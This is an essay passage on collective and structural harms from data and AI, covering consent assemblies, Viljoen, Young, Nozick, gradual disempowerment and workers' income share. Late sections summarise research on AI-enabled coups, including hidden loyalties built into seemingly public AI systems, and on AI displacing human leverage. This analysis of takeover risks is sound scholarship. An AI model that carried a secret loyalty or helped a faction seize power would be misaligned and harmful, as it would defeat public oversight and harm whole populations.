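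Data trusts and data cooperatives pool people's bargaining power. In a trust, a trustee manages people's data and must act in their interest, while the members of a cooperative decide together how to use it. Choksi and colleagues note that people can't currently transfer some GDPR rights, such as erasure, to a trustee. A more serious weakness is that both arrangements cover only the people who join. Suppose a hospital wanted to make a simple statistical estimate from patient records, but a fifth of the patients, typical of the rest, put theirs in a trust that refused to share them. The error in such an estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so the hospital's error would rise by only about 12%.

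### Consent by lottery

*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, January 2026) proposes "consent assemblies" that would also speak for people who haven't joined any group. They are based on citizens' assemblies, which Ireland has used for questions such as abortion. A regulator or company would ask for consent to a particular use of data. Organisers would invite a random sample of the population, typically 10,000 to 30,000 people, and draw 30 to 200 members by lottery from those who accept, so that the panel resembles the population. Members would hear from companies, regulators and campaigners, then agree, refuse or set conditions. Marginalised groups could decide separately where their concerns differ.

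Kyi and colleagues used speculative design, a method for imagining how things could work, to write two scenarios, one for replacing cookie banners and one for governing the training of generative AI. An outside expert on citizens' assemblies checked whether the scenarios were realistic, but Kyi and colleagues haven't tried the approach with real people.

Their evidence that such panels can agree comes from other studies. In one, people negotiating over privacy and smart devices reached agreement in 97.5% of scenarios, in just over three minutes. In another, 75% of the policies that citizens' assemblies proposed had the support of more than 90% of members. But assemblies mostly propose what their members can agree on, and privacy on a smart speaker is a much easier subject than whether a company may train AI on a country's medical records.

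An assembly's authority would have to come from being representative and fair, as a jury's does, which makes the assembly a form of democratic data governance. Its agreement isn't consent in the way a patient's agreement to surgery is, because people who lost the vote or were never invited haven't waived any claim.

Tennison, who runs the campaign group Connected by Data, is more interested in what communities could do without a veto. Her group commissioned a legal analysis of three hypothetical British cases in which an automated system hurts people without using data about them. In one, London's police use anonymous arrest statistics to decide where to patrol, and officers end up stopping and searching more people in neighbourhoods they already over-policed. The residents have no data protection rights against the system. They could ask a court to review it, but they would have three months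 to do so, would need at least £20,000 to £30,000, and would get no compensation if they won.

She rates a right to be consulted during an organisation's impact assessment of its system as highly feasible, and community control over data as hardly feasible. Even a legal requirement of community consent might change little. If it had the GDPR's exceptions for legal duties, public tasks and legitimate interests, each of her three cases would fall under one of them.

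### Who decides for the group?

Few groups have anything like a tribal council. The photo licences came from one project leader in each organisation, and one of these leaders worried about leading "my community astray". An Indian government committee proposed in 2020 that public bodies and non-profit organisations act as trustees for communities' data, but the government hasn't adopted the idea.

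The mandate a representative needs depends on her powers. She needs a strong one if her agreement binds everyone in the group, but a minimal one if she can only complain to a regulator, because a regulator can reject a bad complaint without anyone in the group losing anything. Similarly, Tennison wants broad consultation before a system goes into use and low barriers for small groups that discover harm afterwards.

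A group's rights can also give it power over its own members. Tennison quotes the legal scholar Asaf Lubin's warning about "unjust collectives" that put the majority's interests first. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court refused to let a woman challenge her tribe's membership rule in federal court. The rule excluded the children of women who married outside the tribe, but not the children of men who did. The group that banned pharmaceutical uses of its photos put some members on probation after they reacted badly to its expression of support for Black Lives Matter. Choksi and colleagues report that some were only beginning to return five years later. A parent who wants a growth drug for a child with dwarfism may also disagree with the group's ban.

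Tennison replies that minorities would gain most from collective rights, since AI systems tend to work best for the majority, and that these rights should add to individual ones, not replace them. So a group's consent shouldn't override a member's refusal. The harder case is a member who wants to consent when the group objects. The parent can give researchers photos of her own child whatever the organisation thinks, but a tribe member who gives her DNA to a study also reveals something about everyone who refused.

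### Groups that don't know they exist

An algorithmic group can't use any of these arrangements until somebody discovers it. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a risk model that counted foreign nationality against people applying for childcare benefits. Officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay large sums. Once the parents, their lawyers and journalists worked out what was happening, the parents became an organised group with influence. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but by then many families had fallen deeply into debt.

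Unstable membership doesn't always prevent collective action, but it can delay action until after the damage. That is a good reason to place duties on whoever does the sorting, such as Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's limits on reuse or a requirement to publish how a model treats different people. These duties still apply when the model changes and people move between groups.

### When the group is everyone

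The Havasupai could ban the university's employees from their reservation because the university was an outsider. Tennison describes a case where such a ban is much harder. Satellite navigation systems divert drivers from busy roads into quiet streets, and the people affected include nearly everyone who drives, walks or lives near a road. Such a group can't agree on a common demand, because the diversions give some members quicker journeys and others more noise.

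She responds by looking for smaller groups who lose, such as the residents of the streets that drivers use as shortcuts. This works when the losses are uneven. A government file on 340 million Americans also puts some people, including journalists and the users of a Muslim prayer app, at more risk than others, and their organisations could object on their behalf. But the whole population, officials included, shares the harm of living under an agency that can look up anyone, so no smaller group has a special claim to complain about it.

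The agency is still a specific opponent, and the public can make demands of it. But the legislature speaks for the whole public, and it doesn't need a group right because it can pass a law.

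## What do structural accounts see that individual rights miss?

Structural accounts look for harm in how people and institutions stand in relation to each other. The three discussed here address different questions, and a reader can accept any one of them and reject the other two. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen has a theory about data and who should control its collection. Iris Marion Young, who invented the example of Sandy's search for a home, wanted to know who must fix an injustice that nobody committed. The political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe tried to explain how a technology can lead to disaster when nobody misuses it and nothing breaks.

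### Adam's tattoo and Ben's arrest

*A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) starts with a 2018 report by privacy activists that the FBI had given nineteen companies and academic groups access to thousands of pictures of prisoners' and arrestees' tattoos to develop software that could identify people and recognise gang symbols.

She then imagines a company that trains such software on pictures from a website for tattoo enthusiasts. Adam, who regrets his time in a gang, posts his tattoo there and labels it as a gang symbol, hoping to help identify other members. The police use the software to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam consented and approves of the result, but Ben may never have heard of the website.

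Viljoen calls the tie between Adam and the company vertical and the tie between Adam and Ben horizontal. The horizontal tie connects everyone whose pictures the company collected with everyone the police might stop because of those pictures. If Adam had kept his picture to himself, other people's pictures of the same tattoo would have served the same purpose.

Learning about Ben from Adam's data is a consent externality, as when a cousin's DNA test reveals something about you. Viljoen accepts that description but thinks it misses something, because an externality is usually an unwanted by-product. A factory owner would probably eliminate the smoke if doing so cost nothing, but a data company wouldn't give up its ability to learn about Ben from Adam, because that is much of what it sells. This explains why companies work so hard to collect records that are nearly worthless individually.

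Ben, like the insurance applicants screened for depression, has no rights over the data that exposes him. The usual reforms, which make companies pay people for their data or give people stronger rights to refuse to share it, would therefore help Adam but not Ben, although both men have the same interest in not being treated as gang members because of a tattoo.

For Viljoen, collecting data is wrong when it creates or worsens oppression, exploitation or domination. US immigration agencies bought phone location data from Venntel to find people who might be in the country illegally. Venntel had data on millions of phones, but the risk of arrest fell almost entirely on one group. In her essay *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, she objects to Clearview AI's work for the police mainly on the same ground, rather than because the people in its photographs never agreed.

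This standard also helps decide which groupings deserve attention, whereas a privacy right for every algorithmic group would treat them all alike. Inferring that a woman is in early pregnancy exposes her to pressures that women have long faced, while inferring that she is a redhead who likes cats hardly matters.

### The same water data, twice

Viljoen uses two invented organisations to show what her theory changes. Watercorp, a private company, logs every time a household fills a kettle, waters its herbs or brushes its teeth, building a detailed record of people's daily lives. It can use this record to raise prices at peak hours, steer people towards a client's bottled drinks, and sell what it learns to insurers and employers. Waterorg, the public water authority of a drought-prone town whose driest districts are also its poorest, collects the same data to reduce consumption and plan how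 to share water fairly as droughts get worse.

A law built on individual rights struggles to tell the two organisations apart. If the households didn't agree, both did wrong, and if they agreed freely or got a fair price, neither did. Yet most people would worry more about Watercorp.

Viljoen adds a resident called Cate, who fears that Waterorg will use the data against her. Opting out gives her little protection, because Waterorg can estimate her habits from households of the same size in the same neighbourhood. Cate objects to the scheme as a whole, so she needs a say in it. If many people opt out, the plan may also become less accurate and less fair, which would hurt residents of the dry districts most.

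Viljoen judges data collection by who sets its purposes and whether the people it affects have an equal say in them. Watercorp's customers can at best leave or ask for money, whereas Waterorg answers to the town's residents, and the constitution limits what it may do with any one person's records. Under those conditions, Viljoen would even let Waterorg make collection compulsory, as tax authorities already do.

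Viljoen's comparison is a little unfair to Watercorp, because Waterorg is both more democratic and better intentioned. A town council could vote to use water records to find homes where immigrant families were living with more people than the lease allowed, while a private company could plan for droughts under a strict public contract. Viljoen could reply that the council fails her test because it uses the data against a weaker group, but then her test depends more on equality than on democracy.

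Viljoen thinks people should keep some individual rights even under democratic control. These include rights against anyone who uses population statistics to single them out, and rights over biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints, when somebody uses them to check identity. She also accepts that a woman has a personal interest in keeping her pregnancy private, but a right over her own data wouldn't stop an employer from inferring the pregnancy from other women's data. For decisions about whole populations, Viljoen looks to bodies such as census offices and public libraries, which have long handled information under strict rules.

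### Responsibility without blame

Ari Waldman reviewed an early version of this theory for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend each other's work. He wrote that people who merely use data-gathering technology become "unwitting accomplices" in manipulating everyone else. An accomplice normally deserves blame, but it seems odd to blame someone for posting a picture. Young spent her last years on this kind of problem.

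Young's main example in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) is clothing. The American department store J.C. Penney bought clothes from an American importer, which dealt with an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, which divided the work among factories and people sewing at home. Workers at the bottom of such chains typically work 10 to 16 hours a day in busy seasons, often for less than the minimum wage. Young wants to punish factory owners who break the law, but many of them are close to bankruptcy and would lose their orders if they charged more. She writes that for each factory that closes, two more are likely to open.

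Young defines structural injustice as a situation in which the combined actions of many people and institutions put large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation, while giving others power or abundant resources. Most of those who keep it going are following accepted rules. The usual way of assigning responsibility, which she calls the liability model, involves finding whoever caused a particular harm and treating that harm as a departure from an acceptable normal state. This model fits the clothing trade poorly because the normal state there is itself unjust.

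She therefore adds a "social connection model", under which everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is forward-looking, doesn't imply blame, and can be met only by acting with others. People who commit specific wrongs are still liable for them.

Responsibility isn't shared equally. In a talk summarised by the Carnegie Council, Young named four things to consider: power to change the process, privilege within it, interest in changing it, and collective ability (access to a group that can mobilise people).

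### Ten employers and one program

AI screening of job applicants shows how this might work. Suppose ten large employers dominate a region's job market and each rejects 70% of applicants at the first stage. If they judge independently, someone who applies to all ten has about a 3% chance (0.7^10) of being rejected by all of them. If all ten use the same program and settings, that chance rises to 70%, because every employer rejects the same people. Human recruiters share prejudices, so the real difference would be smaller.

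Suppose also that the program marks people down for career gaps, but the developer has removed any illegal bias by sex, race, age or disability. A man who spent three years looking after his father can't get an interview anywhere. He would struggle to sue, because employers are generally allowed to prefer an unbroken career. Under Young's definition, he may still be suffering a structural injustice.

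The developer has the most power and is the only one that can compare results across all ten employers. It should measure how often the same people fail at all ten, tell its customers what it finds, and offer settings that don't impose one idea of a good worker on a whole region.

The employers buy the program and save money on recruitment. They could have a person choose some interviewees from among those the program rejected. Young thinks nobody can meet a shared responsibility alone. That is true of someone shopping for a cheap shirt but less true of these employers, because if just one went back to judging applicants for itself, the share whom all ten reject would fall from 70% to 49%, though one employer has a limited number of jobs.

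The regulator can impose the same duty on every developer, so a careful developer needn't fear that a careless rival will undercut it. If the regulator also fails to enforce existing laws, Young would simply blame it.

The program's users include recruiters and applicants. A recruiter who notices that good candidates with career gaps never reach her list should raise it, ideally with the support of a union or professional association. Applicants have the strongest interest in change and the least power. Young includes victims among those responsible for change because they know things others don't, and because she thinks treating them only as victims is paternalistic. A thousand applicants who pooled their rejection letters could reveal a pattern none could see alone, but they would probably need help from an organisation with money and lawyers.

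### No bad actor and no malfunction

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) is more about danger than injustice. Analysts had mostly sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers didn't intend. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also considered structure, meaning the environment and incentives that shape people's decisions.

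Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite an account of the First World War in which interlocking train timetables forced European governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a war. The trains worked, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

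AI could make war more likely even if the war itself involved no AI. If AI helped one country track another's missile submarines, the other might fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to strike early in a crisis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also mention monopolies, which bear on whether voluntary steps can shift power unjustly.

Incentives can also make AI systems themselves more dangerous. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Commentators first blamed its vision software, but according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that braking off because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the project. Prosecutors later decided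 not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Incentives can produce such a result, as a simple example shows. Two companies can each spend three months testing a new AI model before release. If both test, each earns €10 million. If only one tests, it earns €4 million and its rival earns €12 million. If neither tests, faults drive some customers away and each earns €6 million. Each company earns more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does, so both skip them and earn less than if both had tested. A more cautious chief executive at one company would mostly lose customers to the other. A rule requiring both to test would leave both better off.

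Writers on AI safety have since taken up the idea. *What we're missing* argues that structural risks deserve attention even if developers make advanced AI safe and people use it responsibly. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, co-written by Jess Whittlestone, points out that the category overlaps with accident and misuse risks and can have vague boundaries. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident with structural causes. It makes more sense to ask about incentives after every incident than to sort incidents into three categories.

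### If everyone is responsible, is anyone?

The word "structural" can also obscure blame. In a forum discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means a risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that the word sounds as if no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. By contrast, he noted, people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

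In the hiring example, the developer can say that the employers chose the settings, the employers can say that they followed the market, and the regulator can say that nobody complained. Each is partly right, and under Young's model, sharing responsibility doesn't make any of them guilty. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* similarly argues that her model plays down the American people's culpability for re-electing George W. Bush and so continuing the war in Iraq.

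Young argues that people who feel blamed become defensive and point at someone else, so they are more likely to act if nobody accuses them. Barry and Ferracioli doubt this in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, because campaigns that blamed Nike by name helped bring ordinary shoppers into the movement against sweatshops.

Barry and Ferracioli also think Young gave up on liability too soon. She assumes that a person is liable for a harm only if it would have been avoided or smaller without them. But if two people each light a fire big enough to burn down a house and the fires merge, both are liable, even though either fire alone would have destroyed the house. By the same reasoning, ten employers who knowingly shut someone out of work might all owe him something. They also object that Young never explains what counts as contributing to an injustice.

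Gunnemyr, in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, argues that participation is the wrong test of responsibility for injustice. People who could easily reduce child prostitution seem to have a responsibility to do so even if they play no part in it, but they have none under Young's model. Gunnemyr would ask whether people caused an injustice, are to blame for it, benefit from it, could change it, or have community ties to its victims. A university lab that plays no part in screening applicants, but could easily measure how often the same ones are rejected everywhere, has no responsibility under Young's test but might have some under Gunnemyr's.

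These criticisms succeed against Young's account of who is responsible, but they don't refute her description of the injustice. They also suggest an answer to the complaint that shared responsibility belongs to nobody, which is to give specific duties to those with the most power or benefit. In Bovens's terms, a responsibility that no forum can enforce isn't accountability. A law requiring the developer to report shared rejections to a regulator would create some accountability, and no injured applicant would have to start the process.

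### Can anyone prove a structural claim wrong?

A structural critic can cite complaints about a system as evidence of oppression, and if people don't complain, she can cite their resignation instead. A claim that fits every outcome is a poor basis for law, and a regulator who relied on one could ban useful technology on a hunch.

A sympathetic review of Young's last book, *Responsibility for Justice*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews agrees that social structures shape people's lives but objects that this settles little about policy. It argues that we need evidence to learn why people fall into poverty and which programmes get them out. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that the effects of technology are very hard to predict, and that scholars still argue about the effects of the railways.

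The best way to defend a structural claim is to make it specific enough to be proved wrong. The complaint about the hiring program implies that far more applicants will be rejected by every employer than if employers judged independently. If the developer's records put the figure at 5%, the complaint would mostly fail. Viljoen worries that doorbell cameras may harm Black residents more than their white neighbours, and a city could test this by counting how often police act on footage of each group.

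Comparing outcomes with and without AI works for harms that happen often, but it works badly for nuclear war because nobody can rerun a crisis both ways. For rare disasters, a structural account can justify looking for weak points and taking cheap precautions, but it can't supply a reliable probability.

Wolff wants a reason before anyone calls a harm an injustice, and counting can't supply one either. But claims about individual rights have the same problem, since no survey can show that people have a right to refuse tracking.

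### When the majority wants the data

The most serious objection concerns people who are outvoted. Cate can vote against Waterorg's scheme, lose, and then have to hand over a diary of her days. The people in the Venntel data are worse off. Immigrants without legal status can't vote in federal elections, so a democratic decision about buying location data could go against them without their having a vote.

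The history of the US Census Bureau, the kind of institution Viljoen wants to build on, strengthens the objection. The law requires people to answer the bureau's questions, and the bureau promises to keep individual answers confidential. In 1942 it gave the army detailed counts of Japanese Americans by neighbourhood, which the army used to plan their removal from the West Coast. About 120,000 people ended up in camps. Congress lifted the confidentiality rules that same year. Decades later, the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer discovered that in 1943 the bureau had given the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans around Washington.

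Smaller institutions might be harder to turn against people. Viljoen mentions Barcelona, which manages some of its data through a civic trust. But Transformative Private Law, a blog that has applied similar ideas to European data law, warns that members of such institutions might not settle their own disagreements and that grassroots projects tend to decline without outside support.

Viljoen answers that democracy, in her sense, requires people to relate as equals, so majority support isn't enough. By that standard the removal was undemocratic however many people supported it. This is a good answer about what democracy should mean, but someone has to enforce the standard, and in 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion order. The individual rights she would keep might not have helped much either, because the army didn't need anyone's name to know which neighbourhoods to clear. A ban on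 using census counts to target an ethnic group might have helped, if a frightened Congress couldn't easily have repealed it.

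## Can power shift unjustly if everyone agreed to each step?

Structural critics judge an arrangement by the position it leaves people in, but the American philosopher Robert Nozick thought they should look at how it came about. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that a distribution of property is just if people first acquired their property fairly and then transferred it voluntarily, such as by sale or gift. In his view, any theft or fraud along the way must be put right, but it doesn't matter how unequal the result is.

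Nozick's best-known example is about Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star of the time. It begins with whatever distribution of money you think fair, such as equal shares. Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket. A million people come to watch, so he earns $250,000, far more than anyone else has. Each fan had a right to the 25 cents and chose to spend it on watching him. If the starting point was fair, Nozick asked, how can the result be unfair? He argued that a government that wanted to preserve the original shares would have to keep interfering with what people do with their own money, and forbid "capitalist acts between consenting adults".

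### A benefits office and its supplier

The same example can be told with an AI company's customers in place of the fans. In an imaginary country, people start using the company's assistant because it gives better answers than its rivals'. Accountancy firms find that it does a junior's work for less and dismiss staff with the notice and severance pay that the law requires. Then the government's benefits office signs up. Its staff cost €100 million a year, and the company offers to process the same claims for €40 million.

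Five years later, the former staff have retired or found other work, and nobody left in the office can run the system without the company. Rebuilding the department would cost €600 million, and running it would cost €100 million a year, as before. Over a ten-year contract, that averages €160 million a year. Unless another supplier appears, the company can charge almost that much, nearly four times its original price, and still cost the office less than rebuilding.

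The company's political influence is a worse problem than the higher price. Parliament begins to debate a tax on AI services, and the company remarks that such a tax might force it to leave the country. Ministers know that benefit payments would stop if it left, so they drop the tax. The company now has a say over tax law that no one voted to give it, although it never stole, lied or broke a contract.

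### Did they have a choice?

On Nozick's account, the accountancy firm let its juniors go voluntarily, even though keeping them would have lost it clients to cheaper rivals. He imagined 26 men and 26 women who all want to marry and who agree about who is most attractive. The most attractive man and woman marry, then the next pair, and so on, until the last two can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick said that the last couple still marry voluntarily, because everyone who narrowed their options had a right to do so.

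G. A. Cohen objected that Nozick's argument is circular. Nozick wants to show that an outcome is just because people chose it freely, but on his definition we can't tell whether they chose freely until we know whether the people who limited their options acted justly. Still, the objection doesn't prove that the firm's rivals wronged it. Competitors don't wrong a bakery when it has to buy a better oven to keep up with them, so the harm a firm would suffer by refusing is a weak reason to call the result unjust.

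Chamberlain's fans spent their own money, but the official who signed the benefits office contract gave away something that belonged to the public, the state's ability to pay benefits without a company's cooperation. She had no authority to do that on her own, just as a patient can't consent to her neighbour's operation. Nozick's argument covers only what people own, so it can't justify this step. The government might reply that voters elected it to make such contracts. That is a fair defence of buying a €40 million service, but voters had no chance to consider the company's influence over tax law, because it wasn't in the contract.

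### Losing power without being asked

Nozick also said that Chamberlain's earnings take nothing from people who stay at home, since they keep whatever they had. Cohen replied that what you can do with your money depends on how much other people have. Someone rich enough can outbid you for a house or influence your government. The fans may not have thought about that when they bought their tickets, and their children, who will grow up in the less equal society, never bought any.

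Consent externalities can affect bargaining power as well as privacy. Suppose that a strike by the government's clerks succeeds only if it stops more than half of all clerical work, and that a hundred departments each do 1% of that work. Once fifty departments have replaced their clerks with AI, one after another, even a strike by every remaining clerk can't succeed. The clerks in the other fifty departments have lost their strongest source of bargaining power because of decisions they had no part in.

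It is less clear whether losing this leverage wrongs the clerks, since nobody has a right to be indispensable to an employer. The loss matters more if the threat of a strike made the government respect rights the clerks do have, such as the right to safe working conditions. If courts and elections protect those rights anyway, the clerks have suffered a setback but probably not an injustice.

### The only waterhole

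Nozick accepted a limit on property that he adapted from John Locke. Nobody may acquire something if this leaves other people worse off than if it had remained free for everyone to use. A man can't take over the only waterhole in a desert and charge what he likes. Nozick added that if nobody may appropriate all the world's drinkable water, nobody may buy it all either. So he agreed that a series of purchases can be illegitimate as a whole even if each one is innocent in itself, though he didn't expect free markets to produce such cases.

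An AI company could say that it is more like a researcher who invents a drug. Nozick thought the researcher may refuse to sell the drug, because without him nobody would have had it. This is a good answer to someone who wants the company's assistant and can't afford it, but a poor one to the benefits office, which would still have a working department if the company had never existed. The office's alternatives disappeared because of the company's success, even though the company didn't own them.

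People disagree even about whether someone may knowingly give up his own future choices. Nozick thought a free society would let a man sell himself into slavery. John Stuart Mill had argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that it should not, because the reason for respecting the man's choice is his freedom, and the sale ends it. Mill's argument is stronger, and it applies with more force when the people who lose their choices never made the bargain. The next parliament still has the right to refuse the company's terms, but in practice it can't.

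### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar worry to whole societies. It argues that people keep institutions working in their interest partly deliberately, by voting or boycotting companies, and partly because institutions need them. A government that depends on its people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers can't treat them too badly for long. If AI does those jobs better and more cheaply, that need weakens, even if every AI system does exactly as it is told.

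Companies mostly make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because somebody pays them to work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP. As AI replaces workers, their wages shrink, and companies have less reason to make what they want. A manager who wants to keep people in charge can't do much about this, because a firm that has people check every decision may lose to a faster rival. Governments also tax and regulate human workers much more than they do AI. People stop training for jobs they expect to vanish, so fewer are able to do them.

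In discussing the state, Kulveit and colleagues mainly compare it to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. Such a government doesn't need much tax from its people, so it has less reason to listen to them, and it can use that income to keep the army and powerful families loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in the same position.

Governments have also needed people to enforce their orders. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, perhaps because they have relatives in it, and a ruler who abuses the groups they come from risks losing their support. Automated weapons would remove that check, and AI surveillance could help officials break up a protest before it starts. Judges and officials use discretion when a rule would produce an absurd result. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the rules instead, citizens might need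 an AI system just to understand them.

Culture depends on people too. An ideology that destroys its community of believers usually disappears with them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could keep such an ideology going by producing and spreading it themselves.

One institution could offset harm caused by another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on the state just as it stopped depending on them. They describe a milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", in which people grow richer but have less and less influence over what happens. In "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities. They think this could end in human extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

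The argument depends on AI eventually outperforming people at almost everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption has held up well so far. The political part of the argument is more doubtful. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil wealth tends to go with less democratic government, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this ten years later after tracking countries over long periods. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

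Pensioners are also hard for the theory to explain. Rich democracies don't need them as workers or soldiers, yet politicians are careful not to offend them. Being needed may be better at explaining how people won political rights than at predicting whether they will keep them. But pensioners live under governments that still need most other adults, and there has not yet been a government that needed almost nobody.

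### When somebody does seize power

Some researchers worry more about a deliberate takeover. *AI-enabled coups*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers AI systems that outperform the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. It identifies AI company leaders, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and warns that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

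Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people. In August 1991, a coup attempt by Soviet hardliners collapsed within three days, partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Forethought describes three ways AI could remove the need for such cooperation. A leader could replace the people he depends on with AI systems loyal to him alone. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve the public. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use it to plan an attack nobody else could match.

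A coup is a crime, and Nozick would condemn it too. Coup plotters can be identified, at least in principle, and there are specific signs to look for, such as hidden loyalties in a military system. The difficulty is catching them in time, because a successful plotter will control the courts that should judge him. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control, by contrast, as unintentional and says that it involves many agents, which is why it is so hard to say who should answer for it.

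Gradual change can also make a coup easier. If an army lawfully replaces half its soldiers with machines, a plotter who controls the machines needs to win over only half as many people. This is a reason to care about Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons, apart from the risk that the weapons might hit the wrong target. It is also a reason for laws that require many people to agree before anyone can change what military AI will obey.

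### Workers' falling share

Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching the share of national income that goes to workers. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income earned from production in the country. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half. The 1929 share was 49.5%, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*, a table of official data.

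The fall seems to have sped up. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) gives 58% for 1980 and 51.4% for the third quarter of 2025, an average drop of about 0.15 percentage points a year. That was followed by a drop of 1.8 points in a single year. Some of the recent drop may be due to the government's revision of its income data in September 2026.

A different measure, workers' share of business output, was 53.0% in the same quarter, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) called the lowest since its series began in 1947. But most of the decline came before today's AI. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, twelve years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

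Economists therefore tend to blame other things for most of the fall. The labour economist Harry Holzer told Fortune (2026) that automation and globalisation had favoured the owners of capital while collective bargaining declined. In *I don't think there's a floor*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the falling share largely predate the AI boom and sees no reason why the fall should stop at 50%. Scheid (2026), writing for the financial data company S&P Global, partly credits AI adoption for rising productivity as workers' share shrinks.

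The jobs data are in line with Daco. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in July that there was little evidence of economy-wide job losses from AI, though it may have made it harder for young people to enter some occupations (Barr (2026), *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*). The figures are consistent with the early stages of gradual disempowerment, but they would look much the same if AI had done very little so far.

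*The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (Long, 2026) argues that workers' lost share of income hasn't simply gone to shareholders. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68%, while dividends and interest payments grew by 52%. Rental income, taxes on production and the profits companies kept to reinvest all grew faster than wages, with those profits rising by 168%. This is a useful correction about who is getting richer, but it is less reassuring about power, because company managers decide how to use the reinvested profits, which grew fastest.

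### How concentrated is AI?

Barr explained why a few companies might end up controlling AI. Bigger companies can afford more data and computing power, which make better models, and better models help develop the next ones. He also said competition might instead turn AI into a cheap commodity, and he declined to predict which would happen.

Market shares give some support to both. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic had 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage shares. These three alone give 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770, and American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. But Menlo estimated that OpenAI, the leader in 2023, had 50% that year, so it lost almost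 half its share in two years.

Such figures also don't measure how hard it was for the benefits office to leave, which was the source of the company's power over it. A supplier with a tenth of the market can have more power over a customer that has forgotten how to do without it than a supplier with half the market has over customers who can switch in an afternoon.

### Can competition and voters fix it?

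Competition would help the benefits office a lot. Suppose a rival could take over the work for a one-off cost of €100 million and then charge €40 million a year. Over ten years that averages €50 million a year, so the first company couldn't charge much more than that, rather than almost €160 million. It also couldn't credibly threaten to leave over a tax if the rival would stay. The Department of War's quick deal with OpenAI after Anthropic's refusal suggests that AI suppliers don't yet have much power over the American state.

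Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 also found that the price of using a model about as good as the original ChatGPT had fallen more than 280-fold in roughly two years. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model itself, so a customer with suitable computers can keep running it even if the developer goes bankrupt or raises its prices. These models have tended to trail the best closed ones by some months, but that hardly matters for processing benefit claims.

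Cheap AI can also help people with less training. Barr cites an experiment in which professionals who used AI finished writing tasks 40% faster and to a higher standard. Those who had done worst without it improved most. On this view, AI gives more people the means to start a business or do work that once required an expensive education.

Competition among AI companies is a strong answer to the fear that one company will dominate everyone. It is a weaker answer to Kulveit and colleagues, because competition and falling prices also make it cheap to replace people. If ten companies offer excellent AI clerks at low prices, none of them can bully the benefits office, but clerks lose their bargaining power sooner. The companies may also share interests, such as low taxes on AI, and competition won't stop them from lobbying for those together.

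Voters are the remaining check on such a shift in power. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reported that a backlash against the rapid expansion of AI helped swing the American midterm elections in November 2026. So voters can notice the problem and punish politicians for it well before AI takes over most work. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that AI companies can spend their growing wealth on changing voters' minds, as tobacco companies did for decades. But governments eventually restricted tobacco, and smoking fell.

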